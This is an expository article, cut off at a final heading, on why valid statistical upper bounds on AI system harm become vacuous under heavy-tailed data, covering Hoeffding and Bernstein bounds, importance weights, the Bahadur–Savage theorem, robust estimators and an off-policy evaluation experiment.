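# Why statistically valid safety guarantees become vacuous under heavy-tailed evaluation data

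## What a statistical safety guarantee says and when it says nothing

A statistical safety guarantee is a limit on how often a system does harm, or on how much harm it does on average. It is computed from a sample of the system's behavior and stated with a level of confidence, as in "With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 100 of this assistant's answers are harmful." Engineers make such claims about flight software and self-driving cars, and AI developers make them about language models and programs that choose advertisements or medical treatments. A guarantee can be mathematically correct but vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. For example, a calculation might show that the fraction of harmful answers is below 23, which is true of every possible system because a fraction of answers can't exceed 1. The usual cause is a heavy tail, in which a few very large or very rare observations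 account for much of the average and may be missing from the sample.

### Confidence bounds

These claims rest on one-sided confidence bounds. Let μ be the true average being estimated, for example the rate of harmful answers over all the requests a system will receive. An analyst draws a sample and computes a number U from it by a rule chosen in advance. U is an upper confidence bound at level 1 − δ if the rule yields a number at or above μ with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 95% bound, δ is 0.05. A lower confidence bound lies at or below μ with the same probability. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) defines the two separately. The distinction matters for safety because only an upper bound can support the claim that a system does little harm.

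The 95% describes the rule for constructing confidence intervals, before anyone has seen the data. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) explains that if researchers ran the same experiment many times, 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. It does not follow that one particular published interval contains the true value with probability 95%. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory in the 1930s, asked whether it does and wrote, "The answer is obviously in the negative" (quoted in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015). A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that people misread confidence intervals in every population researchers had studied, including people with long experience.

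If a regulator accepts a long series of 95% bounds, no more than about one in twenty will be wrong in the long run, but the regulator can't tell from the level which ones. This error rate holds only under the assumptions of the method used to compute the bounds, usually that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution the system will meet in use. So a sample of polite test questions can't support a bound on the harm from hostile ones.

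A bound is valid if the rule that produces it is correct at least as often as the stated level. A valid bound can still be uninformative. Morey and colleagues give the example of a "trivial interval" computed from two observations. If the first observation is larger, the interval runs from minus infinity to infinity, and otherwise it is empty. It contains the true mean exactly half the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence interval, but it carries no information about the mean. An even simpler example is a rule that always reports 1 as the upper bound on a harm rate, which is never wrong.

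Morey and colleagues describe the classical measure of a procedure's usefulness as how often it excludes false values. A valid bound is vacuous if it excludes nothing of interest. A bound of 1 on the harm rate is always vacuous, because no rate can exceed 1. For lower bounds, it depends on the decision. Showing that an unknown system's harm rate is below 30% is informative, but it is no use to a firm that can tolerate only one failure in a million.

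### Hoeffding's bound

The standard way to get a valid bound without guessing the shape of the distribution is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It requires independent observations and a known range, which is the distance b between the smallest and largest values an observation could take, whether or not such values turn up in the sample. Sutherland (2025), in *Concentration Inequalities*, a set of lecture notes, builds it up from a very simple fact, Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative, the chance that it reaches t is at most its average divided by t. (If more than a tenth of households earned ten times the average income, those households alone would push the average above itself.)

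The proof applies Markov's inequality to exp(λ(x̄ − μ)), where x̄ is the sample mean and λ is a positive number to choose later. The exponential turns a sum of independent observations into a product, so the proof can deal with one observation at a time. For an observation X that stays within a range b, Hoeffding's lemma puts the average of exp(λ(X − μ)) at no more than exp(λ²b²/8). The sample mean gives each observation a share of 1/n, and the product of the n factors leads to

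Pr(x̄ − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λε + λ²b²/(8n)).

The right side is smallest at λ = 4nε/b², where it equals exp(−2nε²/b²). The same argument covers a sample mean that comes out too low, which is the error that matters for an upper bound. Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the result: with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≤ x̄ + b · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

A minus sign in place of the plus, with ≥ for ≤, gives the lower bound.

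Suppose graders mark 1,000 answers as harmful (1) or harmless (0). The range is 1 and ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, so the margin is √(3.0/2,000), or about 0.039. If 20 of the answers are harmful, the harm rate is at most 5.9% with 95% confidence, which is a usable bound.

When analysts reweight data from one system to judge another, single observations can reach, say, 1,000, even though μ is still known to lie between 0 and 1. The margin is then 38.7, and the formula gives an upper bound of about 39 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Because the required sample size grows with the square of the range, bringing the margin back to 0.039 would take a billion observations instead of a thousand.

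The data enter this formula only through their mean, so the margin would be 38.7 even if all thousand observations were tiny. Empirical Bernstein bounds also use the spread in the sample, which reduces the dependence on the range, but no valid formula can remove it. For example, a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of 1,000 on each try, and otherwise causes no loss, has an average loss of 1. A sample of 1,000 tries contains no loss with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. A rule that gave an upper bound below 1 after 1,000 zeros would therefore be wrong for this system at least 37% of the time, while a valid 95% rule can be wrong at most 5% of the time. The lowest valid upper bound after 1,000 zeros is near 3, because even a loss three times as frequent is absent from about 5% of samples (this is the zero-failure bound, about 3/n, times the size of the loss). Most of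 Hoeffding's 38.7 is therefore slack in the formula. The remaining 3 or so reflects real ignorance about values missing from the sample, and it is already too large to tell us anything about an average known to lie between 0 and 1.

### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail when large values are common enough for a few of them to dominate the average. The Pareto distribution, which economists use for wealth and insurers for large claims, is the standard example. With a minimum value of 1, the chance that an observation exceeds x is

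Pr(X > x) = 1/x^α,

where α, the tail index, sets how fast large values thin out. Each doubling of x divides the chance by 2^α. The values themselves double, so the stretch from x to 2x contributes 2^(1−α) times as much to the average as the stretch before it. If α is above 1, these contributions shrink and add up to a finite mean, α/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, they do not shrink and the mean is infinite. The variance depends on squared values, which quadruple with every doubling, so it is finite only if α is above 2.

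When α is between 1 and 2, the mean exists but the variance is infinite, and samples can be badly misleading. At α = 1.1 the mean is 11. Half of that comes from values above 1,000, though only one observation in 2,000 is that large. About 60% of samples of size 1,000 contain none of them. Such samples average about 5.5, half the true mean, and show no sign of the error.

Some estimators handle heavy-tailed data better than the sample mean, whose performance *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) calls "far from optimal". The paper also proves that once the variance may be infinite, no method gives confidence intervals whose length shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the analyst can bound only the average of the 1.5th power of the absolute deviations from the mean, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/∛n, and one more decimal place of accuracy requires a thousand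 times as much data instead of a hundred. Even that rate depends on a moment bound, which is an assumed ceiling on the average of some power of the observations. A theorem from 1956 shows that without such a ceiling or a known range for the observations, no useful upper bound on the mean is possible.

### Importance weights

Evaluators often have data from one distribution and need to make a claim about another. For example, before releasing a new version of a system, they may want to use the current version's logs to estimate how much harm the new one would do. The data come from the sampling distribution, and the claim is about the target distribution. For decision-making systems, these are usually called the behavior policy and the target policy. The importance weight of an observation is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the sampling distribution.

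Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's servers. For each change, it either asks a person for approval or acts alone. The developer wants to release a version that acts alone more often.

| Action | Current version | New version | Weight | Harm per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | 90% | 40% | 0.44 | 1% |
| Acts alone | 10% | 60% | 6 | 10% |

Over the current version's decisions, the weights average 0.9 × 0.44 + 0.1 × 6 = 1. The average is always 1 because each weight has the sampling probability in its denominator, and averaging multiplies by that same probability, leaving the sum of the target probabilities. The same cancellation corrects the mean. The current version's harm rate is 1.9%, but counting each harmful decision with its weight gives an average of 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%. This is the new version's harm rate, calculated without running the new version. Owen (2018)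 gives the general proof in *Monte Carlo*, which requires only that the sampling distribution give some probability to everything that contributes to the average under the target.

The correction costs precision, and the effective sample size measures the cost. It is the number of direct draws from the target that would give an equally precise estimate. For N weighted observations the usual approximation is

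N / (1 + Var(W)),

where Var(W) is the variance of the weights. In the table that variance is about 2.8, so 1,000 logged decisions are worth about 265 direct ones. Analysts estimate the figure from the data as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Owen reports a simulation of a software project's completion time in which 10,000 weighted samples had an effective size of 4.9. One observation carried 43% of the total weight.

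The sample in that simulation included the large weight, but a log can also miss such weights entirely. Suppose the current version of the server agent acts alone in only 1 decision in 1,000. The weight of such a decision is 600, and the true effective size of 1,000 logged decisions falls to 2.8. About 37% of logs of that length contain no solo decision, so all their weights are equal and the estimated effective sample size is the full 1,000. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) describe a related flaw, which they consider "a major defect": the estimate never falls below 1, even where the variance is infinite and the true value is 0. They also object that the formula ignores the quantity being estimated, although the same weights can work well for one average and very badly for another.

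This log can also make a bound fail in two opposite ways. Hoeffding's formula has to use a range of 600, so its upper bound on the new version's harm rate is about 23, which is valid but vacuous because a rate cannot exceed 1. The textbook formula, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the weighted mean, gives a bound that is usually far too low. A typical log contains about ten harmful decisions of the "asks" kind and no harmful solo ones, which gives an upper bound of about 0.6%, while the true rate is 6.4%. Harmful solo decisions make up one logged decision in 10,000, so about 90% of logs contain none, and in all of those the bound is too low by roughly a factor of ten. The formula's actual confidence is therefore about 10% instead of the nominal 95%. It relies on the central limit theorem, which describes what happens as samples grow without limit, and 1,000 records are far too few here.

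The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data many times to see how much an estimate varies, has the same weakness. If a log contains no harmful solo decision, no resample of it will either. Chandak and colleagues used both the bootstrap and concentration inequalities (the family that includes Hoeffding's) to bound the variance of outcomes in simulations, including one of insulin dosing for diabetes. The concentration bounds have guaranteed coverage but were often wide. The bootstrap bounds were much tighter, but they can fail more often than the stated δ. For a safety decision, the tight invalid bound is worse, because readers can see that a bound of 23 is uninformative for a harm rate, which cannot exceed 1.

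Rare catastrophes give safety data heavy tails even without importance weighting. Owen calculates that estimating a probability ε to within about 10% takes around 100/ε direct samples, so a one-in-a-billion event needs 100 billion. If the size of the harm also varies, a single event may outweigh all the others combined. Long horizons, meaning tasks of many steps, make importance weights extremely large, because the weight of a whole task is the product of the weights of its steps. Chandak and colleagues point out that if the behavior policy gives every action a chance of only slightly more than 10%, ten steps can produce a weight on the order of 10 billion. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) applied Hoeffding's formula to 100,000 simulated runs of 20 steps and got a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 on a score that lies between 0 and 1 by definition.

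### Why the upper bound is the hard one

To show that a policy performs well, Thomas and colleagues needed a lower bound on its average performance. For non-negative data with a long upper tail, a lower bound is easier to get than an upper bound. By Markov's inequality, the sample mean reaches 20 times the true mean with probability at most 1/20, so the true mean is above x̄/20 with 95% confidence, without any assumption about the range or variance. Truncation, which replaces every value above a threshold with the threshold, gives a much tighter bound. Thomas and colleagues observe that removing the upper tail can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the original one, and the range in the formula shrinks to the threshold.

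This does not work for upper bounds. An upper bound on the truncated average may not hold for the true average, because truncation leaves out the part of the distribution that could make the true average large. An unseen large value can raise the mean of a non-negative quantity without limit, but it cannot pull the mean below what the ordinary values already contribute. A claim that a system does little harm is therefore far harder to support than a similar-sounding claim that it earns a high score, because the first needs an upper bound and the second needs only a lower bound.

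This problem is avoidable when every outcome has a known maximum. If a harm either happens or does not, an upper bound on its rate is 1 minus a lower bound on the rate of safe outcomes. Chandak and colleagues apply the same idea to weighted data in general. They subtract the maximum from each outcome before weighting and add it back at the end. This moves the long tail from the top to the bottom, and the mean stays the same because the weights average 1.

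For the server agent that acts alone once in 1,000 decisions, truncating the weighted safe outcomes at 0.4 gives a lower bound of about 38% on the safe rate in a typical log, and so an upper bound of about 62% on the harm rate. This bound is valid and below 100%, but it is too high for any developer to justify releasing a product. It is so high mostly because the new version acts alone in 60% of its decisions, and the log holds almost no evidence about such decisions, so the data don't rule out that all of them could be harmful. When losses in money or lives have no known maximum, as is often the case, this method can't be used, and an upper bound has to rest on an assumption about the tail.

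## The 1956 theorem on averages with unrestricted tails

In 1956, the statisticians Raghu Bahadur and Leonard J. Savage proved that no sample, however large, can support a finite upper bound on a mean if the analyst does not restrict the shape of the distribution. Such a bound therefore requires an assumption about the tail.

### What Bahadur and Savage proved

The theorem applies to the class of distributions that the analyst has not ruled out in advance, provided the class meets three conditions. Every distribution in it has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some distribution in it, and the class is convex. Convex means that if the class contains F and G, it also contains every mixture that draws from F with any fixed probability and from G otherwise. These conditions are easy to meet. They hold for the class of all distributions with finite variance and for the class of all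 distributions whose moments are all finite.

The theorem applies to any test that uses a sample to either reject or accept the claim that the mean is 0. For any such test, the highest rejection probability among distributions with mean m is the same for every m. So if the test rejects at most 5% of the time whenever the mean is 0, it also rejects at most 5% of the time when the mean is a million.

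*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) shows that if a confidence interval contains the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution in the class, it must also contain any given number at least 95% of the time. The result also covers sampling plans that decide after each observation whether to continue, so collecting data until the answer seems clear does not avoid the problem.

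Losses are never negative, so a class of loss distributions fails the second condition. The half of the argument that matters for safety still holds, and a small example proves it.

### Two systems that look the same

Suppose system A never causes a loss. System B causes a loss of M dollars with probability 1 in 100,000 each time someone uses it, and otherwise causes none. An evaluator tests one of them 1,000 times. If it is system B, the chance of seeing no loss is 0.99999^1,000, or about 99%. But if M is $10 million, system B costs an average of $100 per use.

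Now suppose the evaluator has a rule that gives a valid 95% upper bound for both systems. For system B, the rule must report at least $100 in at least 95% of samples. Only about 1% of samples contain a loss, so in at least 94% of cases the rule reports $100 or more after seeing nothing but zeros. System A produces nothing but zeros. The rule therefore reports at least $100 for a perfectly harmless system at least 94% of the time. (If the rule involves no random numbers, it gives the same answer to every all-zero sample, and so it does this every time.)

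M has no upper limit. If M is $10 trillion, the average loss is $100 million per use, but the sample misses the loss as often as before, so the rule has to report at least $100 million for system A. No finite number is large enough for every M. A bigger sample doesn't help. A million tests would still miss a loss with probability 1 in 100 million 99% of the time, and M would only have to be a thousand times larger to keep the average the same.

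Both systems have a finite range and a finite variance, so knowing that these are finite is no use without a number. Davidson (2010) makes the same point in *Statistical Inference in the Presence of Heavy Tails* with a variable whose moments are all finite and whose true mean is 0. With probability p it takes a value near 1/p², and otherwise it is normal with mean −1/p and standard deviation 1. If p is 1 in 10,000, about 90% of samples of size 1,000 don't contain the huge value. In those samples, the textbook 95% interval is about 0.12 wide and centered near −10,000.

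This is consistent with the central limit theorem, which applies to each finite-variance distribution separately. The textbook interval eventually becomes accurate for any one of these distributions, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them.

### Why a lower bound survives

Mixing a rare loss into system A can only raise its mean, so a correct lower bound for A is also correct for B.

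Gat (2008), in *A rigorous lower confidence bound for the expectation*, turns this into a method. The mean of a non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve that shows, for each x, the probability of exceeding x. Gat estimates this curve from a sample, lowers it by a margin that covers the sampling error at all points at once, and uses the remaining area as the lower bound. The lowered curve is zero beyond the largest observation, so larger, unseen losses add nothing to the bound, which can only make it too low. An upper bound would require raising the curve instead, but the raised curve would stay above zero all the way to infinity, and the area under it would be infinite.

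Gat applied the method to a disputed survey of violent deaths in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, using counts from 47 clusters of 40 households. The average was 6.4 deaths per cluster. The usual normal-theory formula gives a 97.5% lower bound of 4.0, while two versions of Gat's bound give 2.3 and 2.8. Dropping every assumption about the upper tail therefore lowers the bound by a third or so, which seems reasonable.

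Work from 2026 has refined such bounds. Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, study cautious estimates of average revenue, where the danger is overestimation. Their estimate is the lowest mean among all distributions within a certain distance of the sample. They prove that this estimator is asymptotically the least pessimistic choice under their criterion, and it needs no moment bound. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) likewise assumes only that observations are non-negative, and allows infinite variance. Neither paper offers a way to bound an average loss from above.

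### What each assumption buys

Systems A and B also show how much an assumption helps. After n tests without a loss, the zero-failure bound still allows for an event with a probability of up to about 3/n. The lowest valid upper bound on the average is the most that such an event could add to it.

If no single loss can exceed b, the event adds at most 3b/n to the average loss. For example, if an AI agent can't spend more than $10,000 per transaction, 1,000 transactions without a loss can support a bound of $30 on the average loss per transaction.

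Suppose instead that the analyst has no cap on single losses but knows that the average squared loss is at most u, which also limits the variance. An event with probability π and size M contributes πM² to that average, so M is at most √(u/π), and the event adds at most πM = √(uπ) to the mean. Setting π to 3/n gives √(3u/n). A moment bound of order 1+ε, meaning that the average of X^(1+ε) is at most u, leads by the same steps to

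u^(1/(1+ε)) · (3/n)^(ε/(1+ε)).

The error therefore shrinks in proportion to n^(−ε/(1+ε)). When ε = 1, the exponent is −1/2, which is the usual square-root rule. When ε = 0.1, it is −1/11, so one more decimal place of accuracy takes 100 billion times as much data. To prove that no estimator can beat this rate, Devroye and colleagues use a pair of distributions much like A and B. One puts a small probability on a large positive value and the other puts the same probability on its negative, so most of the evidence that distinguishes them comes from a rare event.

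The table gives sample sizes for a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence when b or u equals 1. No valid method can achieve this margin with fewer samples than the middle column, which follows from the formulas above. The last column gives a sample size that is enough whatever the data look like, using Hoeffding's formula in the first row and a truncated mean in the other two.

| What the analyst knows | Loss-free tests needed at minimum | Tests that are always enough |
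|---|---|---|
| No loss exceeds 1 | 30 | 150 |
| Average of X² is at most 1 (ε = 1) | 300 | 4,800 |
| Average of X^1.1 is at most 1 (ε = 0.1) | 300 billion | 1.3 billion billion |

At a million tests a day, 300 billion tests would take more than 800 years. A moment bound with a small ε makes a finite upper bound possible, but that bound will usually be vacuous in practice.

### Three estimators for heavy tails

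The truncated mean in the table comes from Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*. Their version counts every observation above a threshold as zero (and not as the threshold itself). For the observation numbered t, the threshold is

(u·t / ln(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)),

so it rises as data accumulate. Unlike truncation without a moment bound, this method can also give an upper bound, because the analyst can limit how much it cuts off. Any value X above a threshold B is smaller than X^(1+ε)/B^ε, so the discarded part of the mean is at most u/B^ε. With u = 1, ε = 1 and a threshold of 40, that is at most 1/40. Adding this allowance to the sampling error gives a total margin of at most 4u^(1/(1+ε)) · (ln(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)). All of this depends on u. If the true moment is larger than the analyst assumed, the bound can fail and the sample may give no warning.

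The median-of-means estimator keeps every observation at its full value. The analyst divides the data into blocks, averages each block and reports the median of the averages. In the version that Devroye and colleagues analyze, the number of blocks is ln(1/δ), rounded up, which is 3 for 95% confidence and 14 for an error probability of one in a million. A block's average misses the true mean by more than 5.4 of its own standard deviations with probability at most 3.4%. The median can be that far off only if at least half the block averages are, and because the blocks are independent, the probability of this falls exponentially as the number of blocks grows. A single enormous observation distorts only one block's average and leaves the median nearly unchanged.

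*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) describes the sample mean as the number y for which the differences X − y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator, which Olivier Catoni published in 2012, applies an "influence function" to each difference before adding. The function leaves small differences almost unchanged but can grow as slowly as a logarithm for large ones, so an extreme observation still counts, but far less than in proportion to its size. The basic form of the estimator requires the analyst to know the variance and to fix the confidence level in advance.

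Median-of-means and Catoni's estimator improve on the sample mean mainly at very high confidence. If the analyst knows only the variance σ² and accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the bound fails, the guaranteed error bound for the sample mean is 1,000 times σ/√n, and Catoni proved that this can't be improved much. The bound is about 30 times σ/√n for median-of-means and a little over 5 times for Catoni's estimator. At 95% confidence, the sample mean has a smaller bound than median-of-means, about 4.5 times σ/√n compared with 15. An evaluator who wants a 95% bound therefore gains nothing from the median-of-means guarantee, at least with these constants.

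Devroye and colleagues also asked whether one estimate can work for all confidence levels, down to error probabilities that are exponentially small in n. They proved that it can if the analyst knows either the variance to within a constant factor or an upper bound on the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. Such an estimate also exists if the distribution is symmetric around its mean. None exists for the class of all distributions with finite variance.

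Some of these estimators, such as median-of-means, don't use the variance. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) describes a newer one, by Lee and Valiant, that matches Catoni's accuracy without it. But the margin around the estimate depends on σ, so computing a bound still requires the variance. For system B with M = $10 million, σ is about $31,600 and the margin is about $15,000. Median-of-means returns $0 in nearly every sample of 1,000. That error of $100 is well within the margin, so the guarantee holds, but an evaluator who has seen only zeros can't compute the margin from them.

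### Can the data supply the missing number?

Estimating the variance, or some other moment, from the same sample cannot replace a known bound, as Bahadur and Savage's paper already shows. Chen's notes use the theorem to show that the variance is "uncontrollable", which means that no quantity computed from the data exceeds it with any guaranteed probability across the whole class. System B illustrates why, since its sample variance is zero in 99% of samples. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) concludes that bounds that stay valid under continuous monitoring also need a known moment bound.

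In *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) establish how much less than a moment bound is enough when the variance is finite but unknown. They define a number α between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the variance comes from values of moderate size. Let ξ be an observation's distance from the mean in standard deviations. Then α is the largest γ for which the values with ξ² ≤ nγ/ln(1/δ) contribute at least a share γ of the variance. It is close to 1 for well-behaved data and large n, but about 1 in 100,000 for system B with 1,000 tests.

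The best possible interval then has a length proportional to

σ · √(ln(1/δ) / (nα)).

Hammouda and colleagues call nα the effective sample size, although it differs from the quantity of that name used with importance weights. For a thousand tests of system B, it is 0.01. Their interval estimates σ from the data, but the analyst must supply a lower limit on α, which they prove the data can't provide. An analyst who assumes only that α ≥ 0.01 gets an interval about ten times as long as one who assumes α is near 1, even if the data turn out to have no extreme values.

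The proof compares two mixtures that share a bell-shaped main part but differ in a rare part. For 200 observations and 95% confidence, the rare part has a weight of about 1.5%, so a sample contains three observations from it on average, and about 5% of samples contain none. As with means, the result is one-sided. A sample can support a lower bound on the variance for every finite-variance distribution, but an upper bound requires the limit on α.

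In simulations, Hammouda and colleagues assumed α ≥ 0.25 and generated data for which α was 1, 0.25 or 0.1. Their intervals achieved the stated coverage in all three cases, while the Student t interval and an earlier method that relies on approximate symmetry missed the mean too often as α fell. When α was 0.1, though, the assumption was false, so the theorem did not guarantee coverage. That result is evidence that the method can tolerate some violation of its assumption, but an evaluator could not count on this for an unfamiliar system.

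Research on "bandit" problems offers another way to measure the effect of not knowing a bound on the tails. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, and its regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best one. Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, show that if the variance is finite but the learner has no moment bound, the lowest achievable worst-case regret over T rounds grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. For a million rounds, that is roughly 10,000 instead of 1,000. If the learner doesn't know ε either, its average regret per round still goes to zero for each fixed ε, but no algorithm can guarantee this uniformly over all ε between 0 and 1.

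So a learner can, in some sense, adapt to unknown tails with moderate drawbacks. I don't think this helps a safety claim, because the regret guarantee is a multiple of u^(1/(1+ε)), which remains unknown. The learner does well in the long run, but no one can ever state a numerical upper bound on its losses.

*Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) gives the condition that makes full adaptation possible. The usual bandit algorithms rely on an upper confidence bound for each option's mean reward, which is mathematically the same as an upper bound on average harm. Do and Nguyen call a distribution visible if the part of the mean hidden in a rare event is never much larger than the spread of the remaining values would suggest. A sample of about 1/p observations will often miss an event of probability p. Visibility requires the hidden part of the mean to be at most a constant a times the standard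 error of a sample of that size, for every p up to some limit q. A margin computed from the observed spread can then cover the hidden part too.

Pareto distributions with a tail index from 1.5 up to 2 are visible despite their infinite variance, because their large values thin out gradually and the moderately large ones indicate what the rest are like. Distributions symmetric around their mean are also visible. System B is not visible for any value of a, because its ordinary outcomes are all zero and have no spread, while the rare loss adds $100 to the mean.

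Assuming visibility can require a much wider margin. Do and Nguyen establish visibility for those Pareto distributions with a ≈ 48, and their algorithm widens its margin in proportion to 1 + a, so allowing for the hidden part makes the margin about 49 times as wide. The constants a and q must also come from outside the data. Do and Nguyen prove that without them no algorithm can keep its regret to logarithmic growth on every problem whose best option is visible. An evaluator who assumes visibility instead of a moment bound doesn't have to specify the size of the tail, but still has to know that a system's worst losses resemble, on a larger scale, the losses it has already caused.

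## A hundred thousand trajectories and a lower bound of minus 5.8 million

Analysts who use importance weights can usually justify the assumption that Bahadur and Savage's theorem requires. They know both policies, so they can calculate the largest weight any observation could receive, which gives the weighted data a known range. Thomas and colleagues used such a range to calculate a lower bound of −5,831,000 from 100,000 simulated runs. Their experiment is a good test of how little a known range may help when it is very large, and of how much a better formula can improve the bound from the same data.

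### The mountain-car experiment

Mountain car is a standard test problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A car in a valley has an engine too weak to climb the hill ahead, so the program must first back it up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Thomas and colleagues used a simplified version with 20 steps and rescaled the total reward of a run, called its return, to lie between 0 and 1. They recorded 100,000 trajectories (complete runs) of a mediocre policy, called the behavior policy, and used them to estimate the average return of another policy, called the target policy.

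Each trajectory's weighted return is its return times the product of the importance weights of its 20 steps. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the largest was about 316.

To find the largest possible value, Thomas and colleagues searched for the situation and action with the highest ratio and assumed that it could occur at all 20 steps. The paper gives this value as 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion. But its reported bounds follow from a range of about 1.5 billion, which corresponds to a ratio of roughly 2.9 at each step. With a range of 2.5 billion, Hoeffding's lower bound would be about −9.7 million. Both 1.5 billion and 2.5 billion are millions of times larger than any value in the sample.

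| Bound | What it uses from the sample | Depends on the range? | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Mean | Yes | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Mean and variance | Yes | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Every observation, in order of size | No | 0.055 |
| Truncated | Mean and variance after truncation | No | 0.154 |

All four are valid. The first two are vacuous, because everyone knew before the experiment that the average return was at least 0.

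### Why using the variance is not enough

Hoeffding's lower bound is the sample mean x̄ minus b · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)). With 100,000 trajectories (n = 100,000) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the square root is 0.00387. Multiplying it by b = 1.5 billion gives 5.8 million.

The empirical Bernstein bound that Thomas and colleagues used comes from Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. With V for the sample variance, it is

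x̄ − √(2V · ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The range b now appears only in the last term, where it is divided by n instead of √n, so the bound improves from minus 5.8 million to minus 130,000.

The middle term, which measures the spread, is small. The weighted returns had a mean of 0.191 and none exceeded 316, so their mean square was at most 316 × 0.191, or about 60. Their variance can be no larger than that, which limits the middle term to 0.067. Without the last term, the lower bound would have been at least 0.12.

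Most of the last term accounts for not knowing the true variance. Maurer and Pontil start from Bennett's inequality, an older bound that uses the true variance and has a range term of only b · ln(1/δ)/(3n). They prove that the true standard deviation exceeds the sample standard deviation by more than b · √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)) with probability at most δ. Substituting the sample variance therefore adds 2b · ln(2/δ)/(n − 1) to the margin, six-sevenths of the final range term. This addition is needed because a sample with little spread may have missed the large values.

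With this range, even knowing the true variance would not make the bound useful, because Bennett's inequality would still subtract about 15,000 from the sample mean. Statisticians have improved empirical Bernstein bounds considerably since 2009, but these bounds still need a known range to adapt to an unknown variance (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025, *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*). According to *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026), confidence bounds for weighted data generally depend on either the largest possible weight or the average squared weight.

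### Anderson's bound

Theodore Anderson's 1969 bound needs no upper limit on the observations. It estimates the probability of exceeding each value, lowers the resulting curve by a margin, and uses the area that remains under it, as Gat's later method for the Iraq survey does. Pascal Massart found the best possible constant in 1990, which makes the margin √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), or 0.0043 for the mountain-car data.

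For non-negative data, lowering the curve by 0.0043 has the same effect as setting the largest 0.43% of the observations to zero and averaging again. Here, that means zeroing about 430 of the 100,000 trajectories. The average falls from 0.191 to 0.055, so the tail is heavy enough that those 430 trajectories account for about 70% of the target policy's estimated performance.

Anderson's bound is informative, but it discards most of the evidence to be safe. It also requires identically distributed observations, so Thomas and colleagues could not have used it on logs that combine several behavior policies. The bounds of Hoeffding and of Maurer and Pontil require only independence.

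### Truncating the upper tail

The bound that Thomas and colleagues proposed combines truncation with the empirical Bernstein formula. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a threshold c without looking at the data that will go into the bound.
2. Replace every weighted return above c with c.
3. Divide by c, so that all values lie between 0 and 1, and apply the empirical Bernstein bound.
4. Multiply the result by c.

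The result is the empirical Bernstein formula with c in place of b and with the mean and variance of the truncated values. Truncation can't increase an average, so this lower bound is also valid for the original average, and the analyst doesn't need to know b.

The choice of c affects only how tight the bound is. At 95% confidence, the range term is about 8.6c/n. If c is 1.5 billion, truncation changes nothing and the bound is −129,703 again. If c is about 2,100, the range term alone cancels the sample mean. If c is very small, the range term almost disappears, but so does most of the mean. For the mountain-car data, the best c was around 100, which makes the range term about 0.009. The rest of the gap between 0.191 and 0.154 comes from the spread of the truncated values and from the part of the mean that truncation removes.

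Trying many thresholds on the same data and reporting the highest bound would give an invalid result. Each bound is too high in at most 5% of samples, but the highest is too high whenever any of them is, which can happen in more than 5% of samples. Thomas and colleagues therefore used a random twentieth of the trajectories to choose the threshold c. From the mean and variance of these 5,000, they predicted the bound that each threshold would give on the other 95,000, picked the threshold with the highest predicted bound, and computed the actual bound from the 95,000 alone. Setting aside a twentieth of the data widens the margin by less than 3%. They also required c to be at least 1, because the true mean could be as high as 1.

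*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), by Léon Bottou and colleagues, had earlier described a similar method for advertising. It sets large weights to zero, using the fifth-largest weight in the data as the cutoff. The paper reports very consistent results in practice but notes that the theory requires a cutoff chosen in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a dissertation that extends the work, therefore classes the method as approximate. In the dissertation's experiments, the truncated bound, which is exact, was also tighter.

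The exact bounds in the dissertation were also looser than necessary. They could fail in up to 5% of samples and still be valid, but in repeated simulations they failed in almost none.

### A bound without a threshold

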